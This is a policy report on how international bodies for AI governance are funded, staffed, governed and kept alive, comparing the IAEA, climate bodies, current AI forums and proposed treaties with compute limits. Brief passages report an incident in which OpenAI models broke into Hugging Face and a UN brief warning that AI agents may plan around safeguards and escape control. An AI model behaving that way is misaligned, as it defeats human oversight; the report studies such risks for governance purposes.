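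Assessed contributions are supposed to be the secure part of the IAEA's budget, but the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of them, have increasingly paid late. The agency already had serious trouble finding cash in November 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). By May 2026 members had still not paid €124.2 million, equal to nearly a third of the previous year's assessment. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) calls the increase in unpaid contributions unprecedented. The agency had spent 99.8 per cent of its regular budget in 2025, so it had almost no unspent money to cover the shortfall.

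In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August. The European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) records that more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid their dues for the year. The inspectors kept working through August, and a team was at Bushehr in mid-September. But the agency had to postpone or cancel other activities, and it could not plan very far ahead.

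Members have discussed enlarging the agency's cash reserve to about €37 million, which would cover one month of the regular budget but less than a third of what members owed in May.

The penalty for not paying is also weak. A member loses its vote once it is more than two years behind. This has so far deterred the large contributors from stopping payment altogether, but a government can stay a year behind indefinitely without losing its vote. In September the United States was late with the dues that fund inspections when it co-sponsored the Board's demand that Iran readmit inspectors.

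Pearls and Irritations describes the late payments as bullying that could distort the agency's priorities. There is no clear case yet of the agency changing a finding to please a debtor. The delays may result as much from American budget politics as from any plan, because they affect bodies whose work Washington supports. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that the State Department had identified two such agencies as directly advancing US national security, but both faced limits on American money. The chemical weapons inspectorate was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November, largely because of unpaid American dues. It may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

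### Staff who have to leave

The agency spends about 74 per cent of its operating budget on staff, just below the Director General's cap of 75 per cent. It therefore has little else to cut when the budget shrinks in real terms.

The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff "to a minimum". Most professional staff work on fixed-term contracts and have to leave after about seven years, though managers can make exceptions. Someone who took samples in Tehran in 2003 would normally have left by 2010. The Iranian case has lasted 24 years, long enough for the staff to turn over three times.

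Rotation brings in people with up-to-date skills and frees posts for countries that have few nationals on the staff, as the Group of 77 regularly demands. An inspector who expects to leave also has less reason to avoid offending the management. But inspectors take years to learn how a particular country runs its nuclear industry and how to notice when something is wrong. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office warned that the agency was about to lose many of its most experienced inspectors and managers, and criticised personnel rules that made them hard to replace.

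A state under inspection can make this worse, because safeguards agreements allow it to reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced enrichment experts. Grossi protested, but Iran's agreement gives it that right.

With this much turnover, the agency's memory depends heavily on its records and procedures. These have worked well enough for staff to press Iran in the 2020s about traces of uranium from activities two decades earlier. An AI inspectorate would have more trouble with rotation. Developers could offer its best people far higher salaries long before the seven years were up, and knowledge of training methods would go out of date faster than knowledge of centrifuges.

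### How climate bodies get their money

Two climate bodies have had their largest contributor leave altogether. The UN climate secretariat organises the climate conferences and handles countries' reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate science for governments.

The United States owed about 22 per cent of the secretariat's core budget, or about €9 million a year of the €81.5 million budgeted for 2026 and 2027 together. When the US government stopped paying in 2025, the foundation of the businessman Michael Bloomberg offered to cover the gap. The American withdrawal from the convention takes effect in February 2027. From then on, the United States will owe nothing further, and the remaining members will have to divide its share.

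The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, about 30 per cent of which have come from the United States. A government that stops contributing owes nothing and faces no penalty. However, the panel is cheap to run because the hundreds of scientists who write its reports are unpaid. Losing the support that US agencies gave to American authors may be a greater problem, although a group of American universities has begun nominating scientists itself.

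| Body | Type of funding | Share of the largest contributors | Recent difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA regular budget | Assessed | United States and China, 45% together | In June 2026, cash only until mid-August |
| UN climate secretariat, core budget | Assessed | United States, about 22% | US withdrawal takes effect in February 2027 |
| IPCC | Voluntary | United States, about 30% of all funds received | US government has withdrawn |

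The climate bodies can survive this partly because they are small and do not inspect anyone. The American share of the IAEA's regular budget is about a quarter, or roughly €110 million a year, which few foundations could replace. Letting one try would also be unwise, because a country under inspection would soon question the donor's motives.

Assessed funding still has advantages over voluntary funding. It leaves a record of who owes what, and a government that wants to keep its vote must eventually pay. But it gives little protection to a body that gets nearly half its money from two members. That dependence would be hard to avoid in an AI agreement, because the United States and China would have the most to inspect and would probably be asked to pay the most.

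### Why some organisations last

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations, 218 had ended by 2015. These lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within their first two decades. Many ended during wars and other upheavals. Security organisations ended more often than average, usually without a replacement. Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to end, and when they did, states often created a successor with similar tasks. Organisations also lasted longer if they had members from all over the world and a broad range of functions.

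By these measures the IAEA is well placed. Its work is largely technical, nearly every country belongs to it, and its tasks range from cancer care to reactor safety. It also has about 2,500 staff, and secretariat size was the only feature Debre and Dijkstra found to be linked with survival. Since the agency has all of these features, one cannot tell from its long life which of them mattered.

The IAEA's history also gives some support to Debre and Dijkstra's suspicion about their own result, that powerful states give large staffs to organisations they already intend to keep. The agency had only a handful of inspectors in the 1960s. It hired far more after the NPT created a need for them, when both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. That shared interest probably explains both the agency's size and its survival. A large AI secretariat's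 size would not keep it going if the major powers no longer wanted it.

Organisations usually survive the loss of even a very important member. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 1984, which cost it a quarter of its budget. UNESCO carried on for almost 19 years until the Americans returned. The World Health Organization lost its largest contributor when the United States left in January 2026, and has cut roughly a quarter of its staff. North Korea's departure from the IAEA in 1994 didn't affect the agency's finances, but it greatly reduced what the agency could learn about North Korea.

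An organisation can survive the departure of members but lose its purpose. Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal from the League of Nations in 1933, and Italy followed in 1937. The League could no longer do much to keep the peace, but it did not formally dissolve until April 1946, after the war it was meant to prevent. In its last years, it would fit Gray's description of a "zombie".

The IAEA does a great deal of work every year, and the large majority of states under safeguards have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, many for half a century. It is uncertain how much the agency contributed to this, because most of those states never seriously wanted a bomb. Inspections at least let each state see that its neighbours were keeping the same promise, which removed one reason to break its own.

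A measure based on survival would give the agency's work in Japan and Iran the same score. An alternative is to measure the time until the other members fail to respond to a serious breach. By that measure, safeguards have lasted since the 1970s in Japan but failed in North Korea within about two decades of its joining the NPT. In Iran, the other members responded in 2006, but in 2026 they could agree only on the finding and not on what to do about it.

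The agency has never had to enforce a limit on the United States or China, because the NPT does not bar either from having nuclear weapons. An AI limit would be aimed mainly at those two countries. An inspectorate that copied the IAEA's procedure would report a breach by either of them to the Security Council, where that country could veto the response.

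## The international AI bodies that exist now

Governments have created a scientific panel, a yearly discussion, a treaty that is not yet in force and several informal forums. No international AI body has inspectors like the IAEA's, and none can limit what a state or company trains. The United States has an accord with six AI companies, and other governments sometimes treat it as a substitute for their own rules.

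| Body | Who can change its mandate | How a member leaves | How it decides | Who pays | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | States are not members | Its 40 experts write the reports | Existing UN budget, plus donations | Borrowed from UN offices |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | Stops attending | Co-chairs write a summary | Existing UN budget, plus donations | Borrowed from UN offices |
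| Council of Europe convention | All parties together | Three months' notice | Parties adopt their procedures by consensus | Council of Europe, plus a share from outside parties | Council of Europe secretariat |
| AI summits | Each new host | Stops attending or signing | Host drafts a text, and states choose whether to sign | Mostly the host | None |
| Network of AI institutes | Its members | Stops taking part | Agreement among members | Each institute | None of its own |
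| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Stops attending | Both must agree | Each government | None |
| White House accord | The president and the companies | Stops complying | Negotiation | The companies | None, though a federal task force oversees it |

### The UN's panel and its yearly dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies on 26 August 2025, and its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how they work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research for governments, much as the IPCC does for climate science. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts up to two days.

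The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The UN Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. A three-year term gives them much less protection than a Federal Reserve governor's 14-year term, and the resolution has no rule on second terms.

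The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its records. By February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the Panel's members, the United States had come to oppose it. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. If the Assembly had used the climate conference's consensus rule, either country could have blocked the appointments.

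The members first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In it, they describe a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). This is close to Hale's early action paradox. They also found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold between annual reports.

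The Panel can also publish shorter briefs whenever it chooses, so it can respond faster than its annual cycle suggests. Its first brief came out on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's models broke into the platform Hugging Face. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system that had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that all three were present in this incident. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that safeguards designed today may fail once AI agents can understand and plan around them.

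The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. The mandate also excludes military AI. The September brief came close to that subject when it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He argues that such panels need both freedom from political influence and enough political support for governments to use their work, and that they decline without that balance. The Panel's funding does little to secure either. The UN must support it "within existing resources", so it competes with other UN work for staff and money. Donors may contribute, but the UN must publish what they give, which partly addresses the worry that a donor could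 secretly influence an international body.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside an existing UN technology summit, and the second will be in New York in 2027. Each has new co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas", so that meeting could produce the first text governments negotiate through the Dialogue.

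Those consultations will inform a review at the Assembly's next session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. The Assembly "may" then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. The Panel could therefore end before its members finish their terms in early 2029. The resolution sets no expiry date and does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. Supporters could reasonably argue that both bodies would continue, but their case would be stronger if the text made this explicit.

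### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, is separate from the European Union. It opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Albania became the 21st signatory to the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The others include the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not China. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 and is the only signatory to have done so, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Five signatories must ratify the convention before it takes effect, and at least three of them must be Council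 of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. If all four came in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

A party can leave at any time without giving a reason, and its departure takes effect between three and four months after it gives notice. The first members of the Paris Agreement had to stay for at least four years.

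Changing the convention is much harder than leaving it. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, and every party must then accept it. A country such as China, which is not a Council of Europe member and did not help write the treaty, can join only if every party consents. Requiring unanimity does little harm while the text consists of general principles, but it would work very badly for a compute limit. The drafters expected to deal with specific issues in separate agreements.

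The convention would do little to control advanced AI even if every signatory ratified it. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model without the convention applying, and lawyers could argue over whether testing the model was exempt, as they now do under the EU's AI Act.

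Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". A party may change its choice at any time. The EU declared that it would use the AI Act, and ten weeks later it postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The convention was not yet in force, but the postponement would probably have been lawful even if it had been. The convention requires little of the EU that EU law does not already require, so it is the kind of shallow agreement that Downs and his colleagues warned about.

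No court enforces the convention. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and each must set up its own independent body to oversee compliance. They must also report on their progress within two years of joining. The Council of Europe's existing secretariat will support the parties' meetings. This gives the convention a practical advantage over most AI bodies, because officials will still be there to ask for overdue reports if political interest fades.

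### Four summits and four agendas

The AI summits have no office responsible for carrying the agenda from one summit to the next. Each host invites the guests, chooses the theme and drafts the declaration, so the agenda can change with each host.

| Summit | Official name | Who signed the main text | What it did about severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Warned of possible "catastrophic" harm |
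| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, but not China | Promised work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries and organisations, including China, but not the United States or Britain | Mentioned safety in general terms |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI |

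The number of signatories tripled while attention to severe risks shrank. In Seoul, ministers agreed to develop proposals on when a model's risks would become severe, in time for the next summit, in Paris. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds. France wanted to attract investment and promote AI in the public interest, and India mainly wanted to make the technology available to developing countries. Many governments care more about these legitimate aims than about catastrophic risk, but nobody was required to explain what had happened to the Seoul commitment.

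The missing secretariat is only part of the explanation. The US government also changed between the Seoul and Paris summits, and in Paris Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A secretariat could not have changed his mind, but it could have presented the unfinished work on thresholds to the other ministers.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most durable product of the AI summits, and it has the support of a permanent office, Britain's AI institute, which provides its staff. Governments commissioned the report at Bletchley Park as a scientific review of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Both covered the risks of general-purpose AI, although the summits they were written for had moved on to other subjects.

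At Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most had not yet let Britain's institute do so. But later that year, the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

The Seoul pledges were more precise. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each framework would define the level of risk that the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. By March 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. None of the three Chinese signatories was among them. xAI had published only a draft and finished the final version in August, three months after its own deadline.

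Publishing a framework also does not ensure that a company will follow it or keep it unchanged. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the safety tests. Google said it had kept its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a promise, first made in 2023, to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody while its rivals continued. Anthropic's change is a clear example of time inconsistency, and no summit had the authority to challenge it.

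### A network that changed its name

After the Bletchley Park summit, several governments set up institutes to test advanced AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU (through its AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a founding member but later created its own counterpart to the institutes.

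The word "safety" soon disappeared from the names of the British and American institutes, and then from that of the network itself. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain now coordinates it, as the United States did at first.

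A body can keep doing the same work under a new name. The British institute still studies dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and the network's members have run several joint exercises to compare how they test models, including tests of AI agents in different languages. The network's technical focus may have helped it survive a change of government in Washington, since an administration hostile to "safety" can still want reliable measurements.

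The network has no budget or founding treaty of its own. It can do only what the national institutes can do, so a government that cut its institute's funding would weaken the network without leaving it. The EU's AI Office is the only member that can require a company to hand over a model, a power it has under EU law.

### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council, whose sanctions bind every state, held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the Council's presidency that month, argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking easier to obtain.

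The invited speakers asked governments for more than most were offering. Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also wanted governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for secure channels for governments and experts to share information about threats. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed starting with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a way for states to verify each other's compliance.

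The permanent members disagreed about how far international AI rules should go. France urged states to write common rules within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the session. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls and insisted that any dialogue be between governments and based on consensus. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Since the United States and Russia can each veto a resolution, there is no obvious way to get an international licensing system approved by the Council.

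The meeting was a briefing, so it committed nobody to act. In the weeks around it, governments and companies took up two of the speakers' themes, incident reporting and outside scrutiny, but through separate arrangements that the US government could shape.

### Washington and Beijing

The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

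Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for AI to remain "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. But Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

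An unwritten promise is hard to enforce because the two sides can later remember it differently. In the previous attempt at a dialogue, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they did not hold a second round before President Joe Biden left office. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that agreement.

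An incident channel requires much less of its members than a limit on AI would. Both countries benefit if each can quickly find out whether an attack came from the other's government or from an AI agent that had escaped its developers' control. Neither country gives up any capability, so neither is much tempted to break the arrangement.

A government might close the channel in a crisis to show its anger. China suspended several military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon six months later, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two governments restored high-level military contacts only after their presidents met in November 2023, and a delay like that would be too long for an AI incident that spread within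 hours.

### An accord with six companies

Six days after the Security Council session, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord involves only the US government and American companies, but it covers much of the world's advanced AI.

The companies promised four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and "morally binding", and that it leaves room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

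The accord originally had no deadlines. A federal task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and in December it agreed on dates with the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

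These deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor has found anything. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. Financial auditors work for the companies they examine too, but public law specifies what they must check, and regulators can punish them for a bad audit.

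Companies' record on an earlier set of White House pledges gives some idea of what to expect. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded companies to make voluntary promises on testing, security and transparency. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public behaviour. On average they earned a little over half the points, and much less on protecting their models from theft. Companies may have done more in private, especially on security, where publishing details could help an attacker. But promises that outsiders cannot check do little to reassure rival companies or other states.

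The accord could last if Congress made it law. Otherwise it depends on a president who leaves office in January 2029 and on companies that face no legal penalty for ending it sooner.

### Whether informal arrangements can grow

Supporters of informality can reasonably argue that nothing else is available. The United States opposes anything that resembles global governance, Russia insists on consensus, and the existing AI treaty has one ratification after more than two years. Informal meetings at least bring the United States and China together, and people who have worked together on a joint test or an incident channel may find it easier to negotiate something stronger later.

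One precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7, a group of large rich democracies, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty, and its members had to keep renewing its temporary mandate until ministers made it open-ended in 2019. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to its standards. A government that ignores them risks being put on a public list, which makes foreign banks wary of customers from that country.

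One of the Seoul pledges, to publish a safety framework, has already become law in some places. In September 2025 California passed a statute that requires large developers of advanced AI to publish such a framework and follow it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for one. Companies can therefore no longer abandon these frameworks entirely when they become inconvenient, even though participants at the summits have lost interest in them.

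Critics reply that informality lets each new host or government reset the agenda, as France, India and the Trump administration did. Informality also doesn't guarantee that powerful states will take part. The Paris declaration was not binding, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Both signed the New Delhi declaration, which committed them to even less on severe risks.

The critics have the stronger case when nobody is responsible for following up on a promise, as with most promises made at the summits. The promises that lasted came to be backed by an institution of some kind. The Financial Action Task Force has a permanent secretariat in Paris, Britain's institute staffs the *International AI Safety Report*, and California's attorney general can sue a company that ignores its own framework. Switzerland, which will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, could do the same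 at little expense by asking a permanent office to track old pledges and report on them at each meeting.

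## Design choices for a proposed international AI agency

No existing AI body can stop a state from training a dangerous model, so researchers, campaigners and companies have proposed new ones. Most have focused more on what a new body would inspect than on how it would outlast a change of government. Two proposals, however, set out treaty terms in detail. One agreement would last for decades if necessary and require a year's notice to leave, while the other would end after five years and require four months' notice.

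### What the proposals would do

The best-known idea, and one politicians keep returning to, is an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In September 2026 a candidate for UN secretary-general made the nuclear comparison, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards for the largest training runs, check whether countries and companies follow them, and help members share in the benefits. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would press countries to comply, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does for the IAEA. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards.

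Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies or data centres. It would check that each country's AI regulation meets a common standard. Members could then refuse to buy AI products from an uncertified country or to sell it chips. A government could leave such a scheme without giving notice, by letting its rules fall below the standard until it lost the certificate.

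*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would let governments halt all training above a threshold. It would combine built-in limits on chips, a registry that tracks the chips, and controls on exports and production.

Belfield also wants the United States, its allies and the leading companies to merge their largest training runs into one project, beginning with a pilot. Others would model a joint laboratory on CERN, the European physics organisation. A state leaving an AI laboratory might keep a copy of the laboratory's models, whereas Spain could not take CERN's accelerators when it left in 1969.

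The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban superintelligence outright and limit training compute to enforce the ban. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve in writing any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and larger runs would be prohibited. Within 120 days, members would move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to adopt a ban now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

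OpenAI prefers a body that would let AI development continue. In May 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed a US-led international organisation that would include China (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). In a newspaper article that July, Sam Altman called for a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Both proposals are outlines, and governments would still have to negotiate the treaty terms.

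The table compares the terms in three of the more developed proposals.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | No set term |
| Exit | Twelve months' notice, and the state gives up its AI chips | Four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances | No exit clause, but a country that stops complying loses access to chips |
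| Voting | The United States and China must both agree | Parties must agree on when to relax the limit | Not specified |
| Funding | Assessed contributions from the United States and China | Not specified | Not specified |
| Revision | Staff propose changes, with a general review every three years | A new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limit | Standards develop step by step |

Belfield leaves these terms open partly because he expects the agency to grow out of the AI summits and the network of national testing institutes over years or decades. That may be realistic, but it postpones the hardest negotiations until governments have more to lose.

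### How fast a compute limit decays

If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a fixed limit becomes 243 times looser in five years (3⁵). They take that rate from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, in which Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. The last column below shows how long a limit of 10²⁴ operations would take to permit models as capable as those that needed 10²⁶ when the treaty began.

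| Yearly efficiency gain | Loosening after 3 years | Loosening after 5 years | Time until the limit is 100 times looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 2024 range) | 6 times | 20 times | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold (draft treaty's assumption) | 27 times | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 64 times | 1,024 times | 3.3 years |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the 2024 range) | 147 times | 4,096 times | 2.8 years |

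Neither estimate covers 2026 models. Ho and colleagues also measured progress by how well models predict text, a measure that misses most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning. Negotiators would therefore have to choose a limit without knowing whether it will be 20 or 4,000 times looser in five years. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is almost two years' progress at the average rate.

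Efficiency gains weaken inspection as well as the compute limit. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because they need about a week for a run of 10²² operations, which Scher and colleagues consider harmless. After five years of threefold annual gains, the same cluster could do in a week what initially took 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the treaty's limit. To keep the original level of protection, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, reaching single chips in about two and a half years.

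This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research, which they concede is normally a bad idea. If the restrictions slowed efficiency gains to 1.3-fold a year, the limit would loosen less than fourfold in five years. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and inspectors could interview them and track where they work.

Such checks would miss research that AI models do themselves. The draft allows existing models to keep running, and in August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think those models could speed up AI research much. That judgement is less plausible now that AI writes most of the leading companies' code. Inspectors under a treaty signed today would probably need to check how companies use their models as well as how they train them.

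### Who should be able to change the limit

Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council makes the main decisions. Its initial members are the United States and China, and both must agree. A Director-General with a four-year term, renewable once, runs the technical staff. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

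Thirty days is fast enough because, at threefold gains a year, the limit loosens by only about a tenth in that time. It would loosen 3.6-fold over the fourteen months that the Montreal Protocol's London adjustments took. But if the two governments disagree, the old limit returns on day 31, so a government that prefers a looser limit can get one by doing nothing.

The consensus rule also applies when the Council appoints the Director-General or adopts a budget, and apparently when it decides whether a member has broken the treaty. The accused government could therefore block the finding. A single government could also block appointments, as happened at the World Trade Organization, whose members fill seats on its appeals court by consensus. By December 2019, the United States had blocked so many new judges that the court could no longer hear cases. But consensus also protects the Director-General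 from being dismissed by either government alone.

A qualified majority rule has no effect in a council of two, since any majority includes both members. It would matter if the Council expanded. With five members and a four-fifths rule, for example, the other four could outvote either the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept that.

A formula run by technical staff would avoid some of these problems. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. A treaty could turn this suggestion into a routine:

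1. Staff choose a broad set of capability tests and record how much compute the best known methods need to reach a given score.
2. They repeat the measurement every three months.
3. If the compute needed has fallen by 24 per cent, as it would at threefold gains a year, the limit falls by 24 per cent too.
4. The new limit takes effect unless both governments vote to reject it.

The WTO already uses a rule like the last one in trade disputes, where a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Under such a rule, if Washington and Beijing disagreed, the tighter limit would stay in place.

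The formula also has weaknesses. Staff can measure only the methods they know about, and a company that has found a better one has a strong incentive to hide it. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that capability tests are imprecise and cannot cover unknown dangers, so they would add a large safety margin. Even a perfect formula would eventually set a limit too low to enforce. After five years of threefold annual gains, the limit would be about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor could exceed in three days.

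For routine changes, a formula that adjusts the limit automatically unless both governments agree to stop it still looks better than the alternatives. The EU's reserve of carbon permits works similarly, though a majority of EU governments can rewrite its formula, while this treaty could require both governments to agree to any rewrite. The formula would have to come with some restriction on research, or the limit would soon fall too low to enforce.

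Raising the limit is a different kind of decision because it requires a judgment that advanced AI has become safe enough. Finke compares several possible tests. A panel of experts could estimate the risk, but governments might disagree with the panel or weigh unemployment more heavily than extinction. Governments could instead wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one, and safe behaviour by limited models is little evidence that stronger ones would be safe. A list of research problems to solve would be more precise, though nobody yet knows which solutions would be sufficient.

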